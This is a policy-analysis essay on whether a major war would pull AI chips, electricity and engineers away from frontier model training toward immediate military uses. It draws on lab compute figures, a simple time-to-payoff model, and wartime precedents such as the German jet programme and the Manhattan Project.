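# Would War Divert AI Computing and Engineers from Frontier Research to Immediate Military Use?

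## The resources behind frontier AI and what diverting them would mean

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A few companies, most of them in the United States, build these models. Building them requires specialised chips, electricity to run the chips, and engineers who can make tens of thousands of chips work together. A country at war would have other uses for all three.

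Suppose a large war begins while an American company is partway through training its next model on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI work. The company would like to finish the model, its customers want answers from the model already on sale, and the armed forces may want the chips to search satellite photographs for missile launchers. Giving the armed forces the cluster would be diversion, which means moving compute, engineers or electricity from frontier scaling to work with an immediate military use. Compute is processing capacity, measured in chips, operations or electrical power. Frontier scaling means building more capable general models by using more compute, data and research effort.

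A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs would have been almost all of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2023, but under 6% of the median estimate two years later. The research group Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same processing power. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the computing power OpenAI could use at about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, the latter a median estimate with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The medians for the other leading labs at the end of 2025 were 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about a million for Meta's AI lab and 615,000 for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's lab. All five have probably grown a good deal since. OpenAI's data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. At the same power per H100-equivalent,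 100,000 would need about 110 megawatts, roughly the consumption of 86,000 American homes.

The company training the model often does not own the cluster. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud providers, so two companies may already have a claim on the machines before the military asks for them. Anthropic told investors in its 2026 share prospectus that its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also compete with it and could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Rival developers also rent clusters to each other in peacetime. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes how Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that Musk's lab had built for its own models. It has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, three times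 the compute of the imagined cluster. The deal also included part of a second site, for a total price of up to $15 billion a year.

### How a lab divides its compute

Training is the computation that produces or improves a model. Inference is running a finished model, which happens each time a customer asks it a question or gives it a task. Labs usually divide their reported spending between research and development (R&D) and inference. R&D includes much more than the long training runs that produce named models. Researchers also try out ideas on small models, test whether they still work on larger ones, generate synthetic data (text that a model writes for other models to learn from) and train models that the company never releases.

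OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI, so inference was roughly a quarter of the total. Epoch AI estimates that spending on the two was about even by 2025, as the number of people using OpenAI's products approached a billion. Anthropic still spent more on R&D compute than on inference in 2025, about $4.1 billion compared with $2.7 billion, though Epoch AI took those figures from reporting on the company's projections late in the year. No comparable split is available yet for 2026, but Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third, and growth of that kind usually means more inference.

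Final training runs take a small part of the research half. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that these runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. As a check, they looked at two Chinese companies that had published their accounts before listing in Hong Kong, and found 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The estimates have wide error bars, and they measure money rather than calculation. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of the actual calculation is probably higher. If OpenAI's 2024 ratio held in 2025, about $50 of every $100 it spent on compute went to serving users, $45 to experiments, data and unreleased models, and $5 to the runs that produced released models.

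This makes the opening example somewhat unrepresentative. Seizing a cluster halfway through a final training run is the most dramatic case but one of the less likely, because most of a lab's chips are doing something else. Nearly all the expected military work is inference, which means running finished models. The chips that serve customers already do this, and a lab can free them by slowing the service or turning some users away. Large labs routinely move work between machines. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years on software that assigns each job to one of several makes of chip at different cloud companies. If half of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was serving users, that was about 870,000 H100-equivalents, enough to meet a military request for 100,000 eight times over without stopping any experiments. This leaves open whether the armed forces would ever need that much, and how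 well hardware laid out for training would work for inference.

There is good reason to doubt that customers would lose access first, however, because their payments fund the research. Anthropic took in a little over two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. An executive who had to give up a tenth of the company's chips might well postpone experiments, which bring in nothing this quarter, rather than cut off businesses that could go to a competitor. Limiting free use and delaying jobs that can wait until night would be easier than either. The order of displacement therefore depends on who chooses. The lab would decide what to cut if officials asked for a certain amount of model use. If they took over a particular building instead, they would displace whatever was running there.

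A lab also could not meet the request with idle machines. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that demand for tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes, is growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to supply them grows three- to fourfold. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in New York in July 2026 that the company already has to make hard choices about which models to train first and which products to expand, and that he expected the shortage to last for the foreseeable future, according to a brief on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, *OpenAI总裁预测AI算力短缺将长期持续* (2026). Replacing lost chips at short notice is also expensive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. The company mainly blamed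 compute bought under short-term contracts, which costs it significantly more than capacity under multi-year deals. A lab that lost a cluster to the army would be buying in that same market, along with every other lab that had lost one.

A government could first take computing power from outside the frontier labs. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five leading labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ranks posts and advertisements, serves smaller AI companies or runs models that anyone can download. Outside estimates from the middle of 2025 suggest that Meta used about half of its AI chips for recommendation systems. Taking 100,000 GPUs from those systems would cost Meta money but do very little direct harm to frontier research. Not all of the compute outside the leading labs is in the United States or suited to the largest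 models, but because it exists, the military could use AI heavily without disrupting frontier research, at least for a while.

### What the armed forces would do with it

The case for diversion depends on time to payoff, the delay between assigning a resource to a project and getting something usable in the war. This delay is short for most military uses of a finished model if the model already runs on a classified network, a government computer network cut off from the public internet and approved for secret data. If it does not, the model must first be installed and pass security approval, which can take longer than everything else.

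Diverted chips would help soonest with sorting intelligence. Satellites, drones and listening posts collect far more pictures, calls and messages than analysts can review. A model can pick out the images that contain vehicles, translate the intercepts and rank the items most likely to matter first. Extra chips make a difference within hours or days because the material has already been collected and the work splits easily into small pieces.

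Software that proposes targets builds on this by combining sightings, intercepts and maps into a list of places to strike, sometimes with a suggested weapon for each. An officer accepts or rejects the entries. An existing system can produce a longer list within a day of getting more compute. Whether the longer list helps depends on how many entries people can check properly and how many aircraft and munitions are available, so any benefit may take days or weeks to appear and may be smaller than the increase in the number of proposed targets.

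In logistics, a model can work out which units will run short of fuel, shells or spare parts, and can revise the delivery plan within minutes when the enemy destroys a bridge. The units benefit only when lorries and ships deliver the supplies, days or weeks later, and only if the plan was based on accurate stock records.

Delays vary most in cyber work. A model searching software for flaws may find one in hours or never. Defenders then have to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine, which takes weeks in a large organisation. Attackers can't use a flaw until they have a way into the network that contains it. Getting that access can take months, though attackers who had prepared before the war might strike at once.

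A new frontier model takes longer than most of these. Months of experiments come before the final training run, which commonly lasts weeks or months, and testing and installation follow. A commander who expects the fighting to end by autumn gains nothing from a model due in winter, but the same delay looks much more tolerable in a war that everyone expects to last for years.

### Diversion and three other effects of war

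War could slow AI progress, or seem to, without diverting any resources. Discussions often confuse these effects with diversion, and the imagined cluster helps to distinguish them. If the cluster is diverted, its 100,000 GPUs keep running but do different work, and researchers can use them again when the armed forces give them back.

A war over Taiwan could cut off new chips, because the island's leading manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced processors. If its factories stopped, existing clusters would keep training models, but the larger ones due to follow would not arrive. A government that took existing chips would set a lab back only temporarily if new ones kept arriving. If the lab's compute grows by a factor g each year and the government takes a fraction f of it, the lab falls back to the level it had reached log(1/(1 − f)) / log g years earlier. OpenAI's compute roughly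 quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. With g at 4, losing 100,000 of 1.74 million H100-equivalents sets the lab back a little over two weeks, and losing half of everything sets it back six months. These figures leave out the harm of interrupting a training run and assume that the government does not also take new deliveries. Without new chips, g drops towards 1 and no later deliveries make up for the loss. That would be a sharp break from recent growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts at about 2.5-fold a year.

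Private investment in AI could dry up during a war. By autumn 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, and commitments of that size depend on investors and lenders staying calm. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a post on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and its risks, describes a hypothetical war in which China takes Taiwan and economic warfare ends the American AI boom. A lab would then be unable to pay the rent on a computing cluster that still had power and working chips. A government might rent the cluster instead, which would look like diversion even though the lab had already lost it.

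Secrecy, by contrast, could make progress seem to have stopped even if the cluster finished its training run on schedule, because the government could forbid the company to release or describe the model. Anyone judging a wartime slowdown by published models alone would conclude that research had been deprived of resources, when it may have been going faster than ever.

### War in AI forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress seldom consider that a war might disrupt it. They usually extend trends in compute, spending and research effort, and any war they include is one that AI brings about. The LessWrong post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticizes this omission in detail. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, China considers invading or blockading Taiwan only in response to America's lead in compute. The overall forecasts of the AI Futures Project,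 the group behind the scenario, do not mention a possible conflict. Yet when the post appeared, traders on the prediction market Manifold put the chance of an invasion of Taiwan before 2030 at 37%, and such an invasion could happen for reasons unrelated to AI. The post's author, who claims no expertise on China, accepts that a model may leave out such shocks, but wants forecasters to say so openly and asks for new work on AI timelines in the event of a war.

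The post's own contribution is mostly about chip supply. It cites one estimate that other manufacturers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a much more pessimistic one that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. A short passage on what might happen if American or Chinese leaders grasped the importance of advanced AI during the fighting mentions secret crash programmes and attacks on data centres. The post does not discuss who would use the surviving chips or for what. Nor does the discussion under *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, where one commenter asks for the scenario's compute forecast to be redone with Taiwan's output lost to the United States, and another worries about trade and power grids. To model diversion, a forecaster would need at least the size of the military's demand, the share of it that would be met by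 taking resources from research, and the length of the war.

There are three main views on how leaders would use the chips they had. The first is that war would leave frontier research badly short of chips and engineers, because commanders would take them to get tools that work this month. The second is that leaders would protect frontier research, even if that somewhat weakened forces at the front, because a much more capable model might decide the war. The third is that military use would help support frontier research, since armed forces that depend on AI have reason to give the labs money, power and chips.

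## The case that war favours AI that works now

The main reason to expect war to take chips from frontier research is that a country can lose a war before a long research project delivers anything. Suppose an army is losing ground every week while its analysts have a backlog of satellite images that may show where the enemy is massing. Another 10,000 GPUs might clear the backlog by the weekend. For a lab with OpenAI's compute and growth rate at the end of 2025, losing them would delay research by a day or two. Almost any official would approve that transfer. Fifty such transfers would take 500,000 GPUs and set the lab back about three months, without anyone deciding to slow frontier research.

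Commanders also tend to ask for more of what they have seen working. An intelligence officer can ask for a tool already in use to handle more images, but no one at the front can request a capability that does not exist yet. The German air force, the Luftwaffe, had this trouble with aircraft in the 1930s and 1940s. A new airframe took three to four years to develop and a new engine four to five, according to *Why did German air power decline in effectiveness* (2021), but the Luftwaffe had little understanding of these lead times, and requests from the field kept delaying programmes. The Ju 88, one of its most important aircraft, went through 15,000 changes during development.

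Officials who allocate resources have to answer for this year's campaign. Budrass (2018) gives an extreme example in *The hun is not always ahead of us in secret weapons*, a long review of research on wartime jet engines. Erhard Milch, who ran German aircraft procurement, took a personal risk when he ordered a jet engine into mass production in May 1943. Retooling much of the Junkers company would cut its output considerably, and the Nazi regime judged officials' dedication by their production records. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, deliberately withheld resources from the engine and from the Me 262, the fighter it powered, and Milch's standing with Hitler fell. Ministers in elected governments face a milder form of the same pressure. They can tell a legislature how many targets an AI system found last month, but they have no such results to report for an unfinished model.

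Almost no one has made this argument about AI explicitly. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* supplies one premise for it, that a war could begin before American or Chinese leaders take seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The post suggests that an American government that did not yet take AGI seriously might even give China better access to advanced chips or chipmaking technology in a settlement, because it would not realise how much it was giving up. Leaders willing to make that concession would be unlikely to refuse chips to their own military.

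### How much better the later model has to be

A simple model quantifies the advantage of being ready early. If a war ends at a constant rate h per year, its expected length is 1/h years, and the chance that it is still going after T years is e^(−hT). Anything that takes T years to arrive and is useful only during the war therefore has e^(−hT) times the expected value it would have if it were ready now.

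If a war is expected to last two years, h is 0.5 per year. A targeting tool ready in one month keeps 0.96 of its value, and a frontier model ready in 18 months keeps 0.47. A government should therefore prefer the frontier model only if it would be worth at least about twice as much as the tool for the same chips. In general, the required ratio is e^(h × the difference between the two delays), so it depends heavily on how long the war is expected to last.

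| Expected length of war | h per year | Value kept by a tool ready in 1 month | Value kept by a model ready in 18 months | Advantage the model needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 17 times |
| 2 years | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 2.0 times |
| 5 years | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 1.3 times |

A government that expects the next generation of models to be five times as useful to the armed forces should leave the chips with the lab in a two-year war and take them in a six-month war. The wait for a new model also depends on how far the research has got. A model three months from completion needs to be only 9% more useful than the targeting tool to justify waiting in a two-year war, and 40% more useful in a six-month war. A government following this reasoning would let a nearly finished training run continue and take chips from early experiments, which use far more of a lab's research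 compute than final training runs do. This would harm the models due a year or two later.

The model leaves out any benefits after the war, although a better AI system would still earn money in peacetime and might deter the next enemy. It also assumes that the research succeeds on schedule. If the research has only a 50% chance of success, the required advantage doubles. If it takes two years instead of 18 months, the advantage needed in a two-year war rises from 2.0 to 2.6.

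The constant rate is also unrealistic, since an invasion may be decided in its first weeks or settle into years of stalemate. Leaders will not know the rate anyway. If they think a war with an expected length of six months and one with an expected length of five years are equally likely, the required advantage is 2.3, whereas using the average of the two lengths in the formula gives only 1.7. The possibility of a short war therefore favours tools that are ready now.

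The model also treats the end of the war as independent of how the government uses the chips. A targeting tool that prevents an early defeat also gives the frontier model more time to arrive, which strengthens the case for immediate use. But extra chips bring diminishing returns. The first thousand GPUs given to image analysis may be worth far more than the hundredth thousand. The formula applies to the next chip, so a government could sensibly send some chips to the armed forces and leave the rest where they are.

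### Germany's development limits of 1940

In February 1940 German leaders seem to have made this kind of calculation for their whole research effort. At a conference on 7 February chaired by Hermann Göring, the Luftwaffe's commander, the General Staff recommended dropping any research or development that did not promise military results within four months, according to *On Wed. 07 Feb 1940 At a conference*, an entry in Back to Normandy's online timeline of the war. Other accounts put the limit at about a year. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Goering’s Big Bungle*, Göring issued a decree that month stopping work on jet engines on the grounds that the war would be over by 1941. The article reports that only about 35 engineers stayed on the programme and that the first large order, for 80 engines, came in 1942.

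Göring's reasoning holds up given his forecast. If the war is expected to last one year, an engine four years away has to be worth 39 times as much as an improvement ready in four months. But the war in Europe lasted another five and a quarter years. If he had expected that, the engine would have needed to be worth only twice as much.

The order's effect on the jet programme is much less certain. Air & Space Forces Magazine argues that German jet fighters might have appeared in 1943, when they could have done more damage, if jet engines and metallurgy had received the highest priority in February 1940. But Budrass's detailed research suggests that the programme did not come to a standstill. Junkers first ran its jet engine on a test bench in October 1940, eight months after the conference, and soon began redesigning it to use less of the scarce metals. In April 1941 the aircraft maker Heinkel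 set up a unit for its own engine, with 295 employees from the start. The figure of 35 engineers could still be right for early 1940, but if so, the programme recovered within little more than a year. Heinkel also paid for a large share of its jet work itself, which may have made the project harder for the authorities to stop.

Other obstacles delayed the Me 262. Bradsher (2014) writes in *The German Jet Me-262 in 1944* that it flew with jet engines in 1942, but the Luftwaffe turned it down, perhaps because it seemed too complex and pilots would have needed extensive retraining. The first experimental engines lasted only four or five hours. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, attributes most of the delay to the engines, which were not reliable enough for operational use until the summer of 1944.

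Budrass judges the engine less harshly. The production version needed replacing after 25 hours, but the average Fw 190 fighter on the Western front in 1942 was lost after about 25 hours. Even so, a serious vibration fault came to light in late 1943. Extra engineers in 1940 could not have guaranteed a usable jet by 1943, so the order seems to have caused a delay of a year at most, and perhaps only a few months or less.

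The same preference for immediate strength probably did more harm to the supply of pilots. In 1938 the Luftwaffe's squadrons were at full strength but had only one crew per aircraft. Its schools could replace losses of 25 to 30% or supply a larger force, but not both. *Why did German air power decline in effectiveness* calls this perhaps the most serious failure of a service in which operations officers dominated decisions.

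### Wiener's computing machine

In 1940 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), sent a proposal for a computing machine to Vannevar Bush. Bush was an engineer who had built calculating machines at MIT and now directed the National Defense Research Committee, which organised American military research. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) lists five requirements for the machine, all of which modern computers meet. It should calculate with digits, as an adding machine does, instead of measuring physical quantities. It should use electronic tubes instead of gears or mechanical relays, and work in binary. It should carry out a whole calculation without human intervention once the data were entered. It should also have a memory that it could write, read and erase quickly.

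Wiener had offered the machine for possible use in a war. The country was still only preparing to fight, and Wiener recalled that his ideas ranked too low for anyone to start on them immediately.

This is Wiener's explanation, eight years after the event, and Bush may have had other reasons. *Vannevar Bush and the Differential Analyzer* (Owens, 1986) recounts that Bush and his colleagues had spent almost twenty years on the differential analyser, which solved equations by measurement. Wiener's first requirement departed from that approach. But Bush did not object to electronic digital computing as such, since he already had such a project under way. *From Analytical Engine to Electronic Digital Computer* (Randell, 1982) describes this forgotten work on a Rapid Arithmetical Machine, which was to take its instructions from punched paper tape. In March 1940 Bush estimated that it would multiply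 two six-digit numbers in about a fifth of a second. The National Cash Register Company funded the work at first, and Bush's own committee funded it later.

The war ended that project too, when its engineer, W. P. Overbeck, left for the atomic bomb project in early 1942. The bomb was itself years away, so this is weaker evidence of short-term thinking than it may seem. The government moved Overbeck from one distant project to another it considered more important.

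Randell judges that MIT led the world in 1939 but was no longer a contender by 1943. He showed the MIT project's reports to T. H. Flowers, chief designer of Colossus, a secret British machine for breaking German ciphers. Flowers had hardly any doubt that the work, if continued, "would ultimately have produced something like the ENIAC". A University of Pennsylvania team built the ENIAC, usually considered the first electronic digital computer, and completed it in late 1945, after the fighting had ended.

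MIT therefore lost its lead, but the field lost less. Perry Crawford, an MIT student, built on the abandoned project in a 1942 thesis, and one of the ENIAC's designers later said that the thesis had prompted their proposal to store data and instructions on a magnetic disk. It is harder to say whether an earlier American machine would have helped in the war. Colossus was working two years before the ENIAC, so electronic computing could be useful during the war when engineers built a machine for one urgent job, but a general-purpose machine of the kind Wiener wanted might well have arrived too late.

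The work Wiener did instead shows that an immediate purpose does not guarantee quick results. He spent the next two years on a device to predict where an aircraft would be when an anti-aircraft shell reached it. The project had a first-year budget of $2,325, according to KubeDojo's online history *The Cybernetics Movement*, and it amazed visitors to the laboratory. Wiener then used two recorded flights to compare his method with a simpler one from Hendrik Bode of Bell Laboratories. Wiener's method scored 23 and 49 hits, 72 in all, while Bode's scored 22 and 55, or 77. Wiener recommended stopping the research until after the war. The predictor produced no weapon, although an official choosing between his two ideas in 1940 would naturally have called it the short-term one.

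### Whether the two decisions are typical

The two examples are a biased sample because both concern technologies that later changed the world. Historians write about jets and computers that might have come sooner, but most of the projects that wartime governments stopped would have led nowhere, and few people remember them. The sample therefore makes stopping long-term research look more harmful than it usually is. It also leaves out long-term projects that survived. Officials questioned the German army's long-range rocket three times in 1940, and the programme seems to have lost only a few months. To find out how often governments sacrifice long-term research, a historian would have to list the projects under way when a war began and follow every one.

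British jet development is a useful comparison because nobody selected it as a famous blunder. Budrass, who draws on Hermione Giffard's book *Making Jet Engines in World War II* but disputes its conclusions, reports that the aircraft production ministry supported the jet only as long as it did not interfere with conventional engines. The order for an experimental airframe went to a firm with no other crucial war work, and still had low priority in 1943. Development sped up only after German jets appeared. Britain continued this long-term project with whatever resources current production could spare, which is a more plausible outcome for frontier AI research than an outright ban.

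American codebreaking followed a similar course after Pearl Harbor. The navy's codebreakers had money for new machines, but they needed to read enemy messages immediately and the codes kept changing. They built a series of narrow devices, most less flexible than a design Bush had produced in the mid-1930s.

Neither of the two main decisions, however, came from a government that feared imminent defeat. Germany expected a quick victory in February 1940, and the United States was still at peace when Wiener wrote to Bush. The decisions support the claim that a short planning horizon hurts long-term research, but they provide little evidence about the effect of losing a war.

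### What would lead a government to do this with AI

Expecting a short war would do the most to favour AI that works now, and a government can keep expecting one throughout a long war. If it believes every month that six months of fighting remain, it will demand a 17-fold advantage from the frontier model every time. It can then reach the third year of the war without having started an 18-month project that would have finished in the second.

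Early losses could push a government toward AI that works now or toward frontier research. If more image analysis or faster targeting would plausibly stop the retreat, chips will go there first. But a government whose present tools are failing has less reason to want more of them. By May 1943 Germany was losing, and Milch accepted a large drop in engine production to get the jet. Budrass explains that German planners generally put a new design into mass production only if it hardly disturbed the factories or performed remarkably better. The jet qualified on performance. For AI, much would depend on whether the armed forces lacked computing power. If they were short of shells instead, extra chips would not help them much right away.

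Doubt about the labs' forecasts could matter even in a fairly long war. Suppose a lab promises that in 18 months it will have a model five times as useful as the targeting tool, and that it will either deliver this in full or deliver nothing. In a two-year war, an official should leave the chips with the lab only if he thinks the promise has at least a 41% chance of coming true. In a five-year war 27% is enough, and in a six-month war he should not leave them there even if he is certain the lab will deliver. Officials have grounds for caution, because the lab wants to keep its chips and no one outside it can easily check the forecast. A lab would find it much easier to convince them that its chances were above 41% if it had delivered its last few models on time, with gains the armed forces could measure in their own work.

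## The case that leaders would protect frontier training

Leaders might refuse to take chips from frontier research even in a desperate war if they believed the next model could decide the war or determine who would dominate after it. They would still want the backlog of satellite images cleared, but they would use GPUs from advertising systems or ordinary customers and not let the military use the research clusters.

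A leader's decision may depend more on what he expects after the war than on what he expects during it. The time-to-payoff model in the previous section counts only a tool's usefulness before the fighting ends. By that measure, a government expecting a six-month war should take the lab's chips even if the frontier model, due in 18 months, would be five times as useful as a targeting tool. But the frontier model would also have some value after the war. If that value is P, on a scale where a targeting tool available today is worth 1, the frontier model is worth 5 × 0.05 + P and the targeting tool 0.85. The government should then leave the chips with the lab if P is more than 0.6. P includes only the benefit of having the model sooner, since the lab would get its chips back after the war and could finish late. A delay of a few months would ordinarily cost a country some revenue, but people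 who would protect frontier training think it could do far more harm, because a rival might use those months to gain a permanent lead.

### Decisive advantage and its critics

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this belief in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that a country with superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the best human experts, could run the equivalent of billions of scientists and make a century of military progress in under ten years. He compares this with the Gulf War of 1991, when the American-led coalition had equipment 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months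 might be enough if AI were by then rapidly improving itself.

In another essay, *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the American government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and the project would "use every GPU we can find". The threat of war would then pull chips towards frontier research rather than away from it. Philipp Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, which checks the essays' dated forecasts, rates them higher on computing and energy than on politics. That is a serious weakness here, because this prediction depends on what politicians would do. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts Aschenbrenner's premises about AI but doubts that a government takeover follows. Still, a government can protect a lab without taking it over, by declining to requisition its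 chips.

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the usual term, "decisive strategic advantage", for a lead large enough for complete world domination. In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points out that advocates of an AI race tend to conflate several claims: that AI could in principle give a country such an advantage, that the United States could get it soon enough to justify the expense, and that it would still be worth pursuing once rivals respond. He is most doubtful that the United States could get it soon enough. He also notes that the United States failed in Vietnam and Afghanistan against opponents who were far weaker by every measure.

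In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon disputes the military claim. He argues that AGI would not free anyone from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A nuclear-armed state could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and if missile defences became very good, it could smuggle small bombs into an attacker's cities. The attacker would have to destroy the whole arsenal at the first attempt, with no way to rehearse.

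Both critics argue against something close to world domination, but a wartime president would settle for less. A model that found flaws in the enemy's air-defence software a month before a landing would justify some protection. Fearon's remarks on implementation are a stronger objection. AI might produce an excellent design for a drone swarm, but people would still have to build factories, agree on thousands of details and teach soldiers to use it. If the model arrives in six months and the weapon takes two more years, the weapon keeps only 29% of its value in a war with an expected length of two years. Cyber tools avoid most of this delay, so the wartime case for protection is strongest when the product is software.

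Leaders might protect the labs even if Fearon is right. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, regardless of what the technology can do. The allocation of chips also depends on those beliefs.

### What officials have said

American official bodies have endorsed the idea in general terms. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gave as its top recommendation a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. According to *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), the Department of Energy repeatedly compared AI with the Manhattan Project in the first half of 2025 and indicated that it would use its power to help. Both took these positions in peacetime, when military commanders were not asking for the same chips.

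People with national security experience are less certain in private conversation. For *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI interviewed senior figures in the field, several of them retired. Pat Fitch, deputy director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, told them that "the most important thing is to get there first". But Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, said decision-makers were torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, thought the military effect of AI would depend mostly on how well the armed forces absorbed it. OpenAI would benefit from a policy of protecting labs, so the doubts in its paper are more credible than the enthusiasm.

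Evidence about Chinese leaders suggests that they would not protect frontier training. Mateusz (2025) found no clear statement from the Communist Party on whether it would seek AI that could prove decisive. The party seemed mainly interested in specific applications. Leaders with those priorities would have less reason to protect general research from their own army's demands, although an American crash programme might change their minds.

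### How the atomic bomb got its priority

The Manhattan Project is the main precedent because the United States put a long and uncertain research programme ahead of almost everything else during a world war. Franklin Roosevelt approved uranium research in October 1939 because, according to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), he believed the country could not risk Hitler alone having atomic bombs. The work started slowly, and Enrico Fermi, the physicist who later built the first reactor, waited months for a $6,000 grant. After Pearl Harbor, the government's uranium committee concluded that the United States could build and use a bomb in time to influence the war, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* In June 1942 Roosevelt approved a report that predicted an explosion equal to many thousands of tons of TNT and described four ways to make the fissile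 material.

After approval, the project still had to compete for steel and machine tools. Wartime suppliers had to fill orders by priority rating, and the project's first rating, in July 1942, was AA-3, the same as for other war construction. According to the army's history (Manhattan District, 1947), the Joint Chiefs of Staff reserved the two higher grades for programmes such as landing craft, aircraft, rubber and high-octane fuel. The modest rating also helped keep the project secret.

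Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that General Leslie Groves took charge of the project on 17 September 1942. Nine days later he had authority to give the highest priority rating, AAA, to anything he could not otherwise get in time. Book Summaries, a website of notes on books, says he won this authority by threatening to recommend abandoning the project. No other programme could issue AAA ratings itself. Groves soon needed them because high ratings had become common. When the project tried to buy $5 million of equipment from General Electric in early 1943, 80% of the company's orders already had an AA-1 rating.

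The Manhattan Project used AAA, the top priority rating, for about $77 million of orders, or 3.5% of the roughly $2.2 billion that Atomic Archive says it had spent by the end of the war. It made most of its purchases under lower ratings and kept AAA for bottlenecks. Even so, it received 41% of all AAA ratings by value between October 1944 and February 1945, compared with 23% for the rest of the army. A government protecting an AI project might likewise need absolute priority for only a few scarce items, such as networking equipment or electrical transformers.

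The Manhattan Project drew resources away from immediate military work, though its own military use was more distant. In August 1944 officials ordered the manufacturer Allis-Chalmers to move about 300 machinists from its main plant to the one making equipment for uranium separation. In September they directed the federal electricity supplier in the north-west to serve the plutonium works at Hanford before any other customer in an emergency, regardless of its contracts. No such emergency occurred. The project also tried to avoid disrupting other programmes. Its magnets needed so much copper that shell production would have suffered, so it borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury instead.

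doc.surf's *Manhattan Project* reports that the project employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak. Berg and Ho put its peak cost at 0.4% of national output, equal to about $122 billion a year in 2025. Frontier AI already costs more. Pruet and colleagues report that American private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024 and that the leading cloud companies were spending several times as much on infrastructure in 2025. A president could therefore fit the Manhattan Project into a huge war economy more easily than he could exempt the whole AI industry from one.

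A leader might protect only one frontier project. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling American AI compute would give a national project four to five times as much as the largest existing project, without any new chips. The government could then give half of the pool to the armed forces and still leave the national project with at least twice the compute of the largest lab today. The other labs would lose their research, leaving the country with a stronger leading project but fewer independent attempts to find something new. Berg and Ho warn that researchers need time for intermediate experiments before they can use so much compute well.

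### Why Germany did not attempt it

Germany had a head start in physics. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin in 1938 that uranium atoms could split. But early in 1942 the German army gave up control of the uranium work. In June, the same month Roosevelt gave his approval, the physicists told Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take years, and he approved only modest research. Gosling judges that Germany was little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning.

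The Bill of Rights Institute's *The Manhattan Project* says the difference arose because the Germans assumed they would win quickly, while the Americans and British expected a long war. This explanation fits 1940 better than the summer of 1942, after the German army had failed to take Moscow. But German leaders could have given up hope of a quick victory and still thought a bomb would come too late to matter.

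In mid-1942, the bomb was about three years away. If the expected remaining length of the war was one year, the bomb had to be worth 20 times as much as something ready immediately, but only 1.8 times as much if it was five years. American leaders believed the bomb could arrive in time and feared that the enemy would get it first. German leaders showed little sign of the same fear.

The British government had concluded by March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, earlier than the Americans did, but it lacked the resources for a full programme while the country was fighting for survival. It sent its scientists to join the American project instead. The United States had two oceans between its factories and the enemy, and enough industry to make landing craft and separate uranium at the same time. An American president would find it much harder to protect frontier research in a war that threatened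 the country as directly as Germany threatened Britain in 1940.

### Whether a better model resembles a bomb

In 1942, the atomic bomb's planners knew what they were trying to make, and experiments could answer their open questions about how to make it. By March 1940, experiments had shown that the rare isotope uranium-235 split when slow neutrons hit it. Once physicists had enriched samples, they could test whether it would also sustain the fast-neutron chain reaction that a bomb required.

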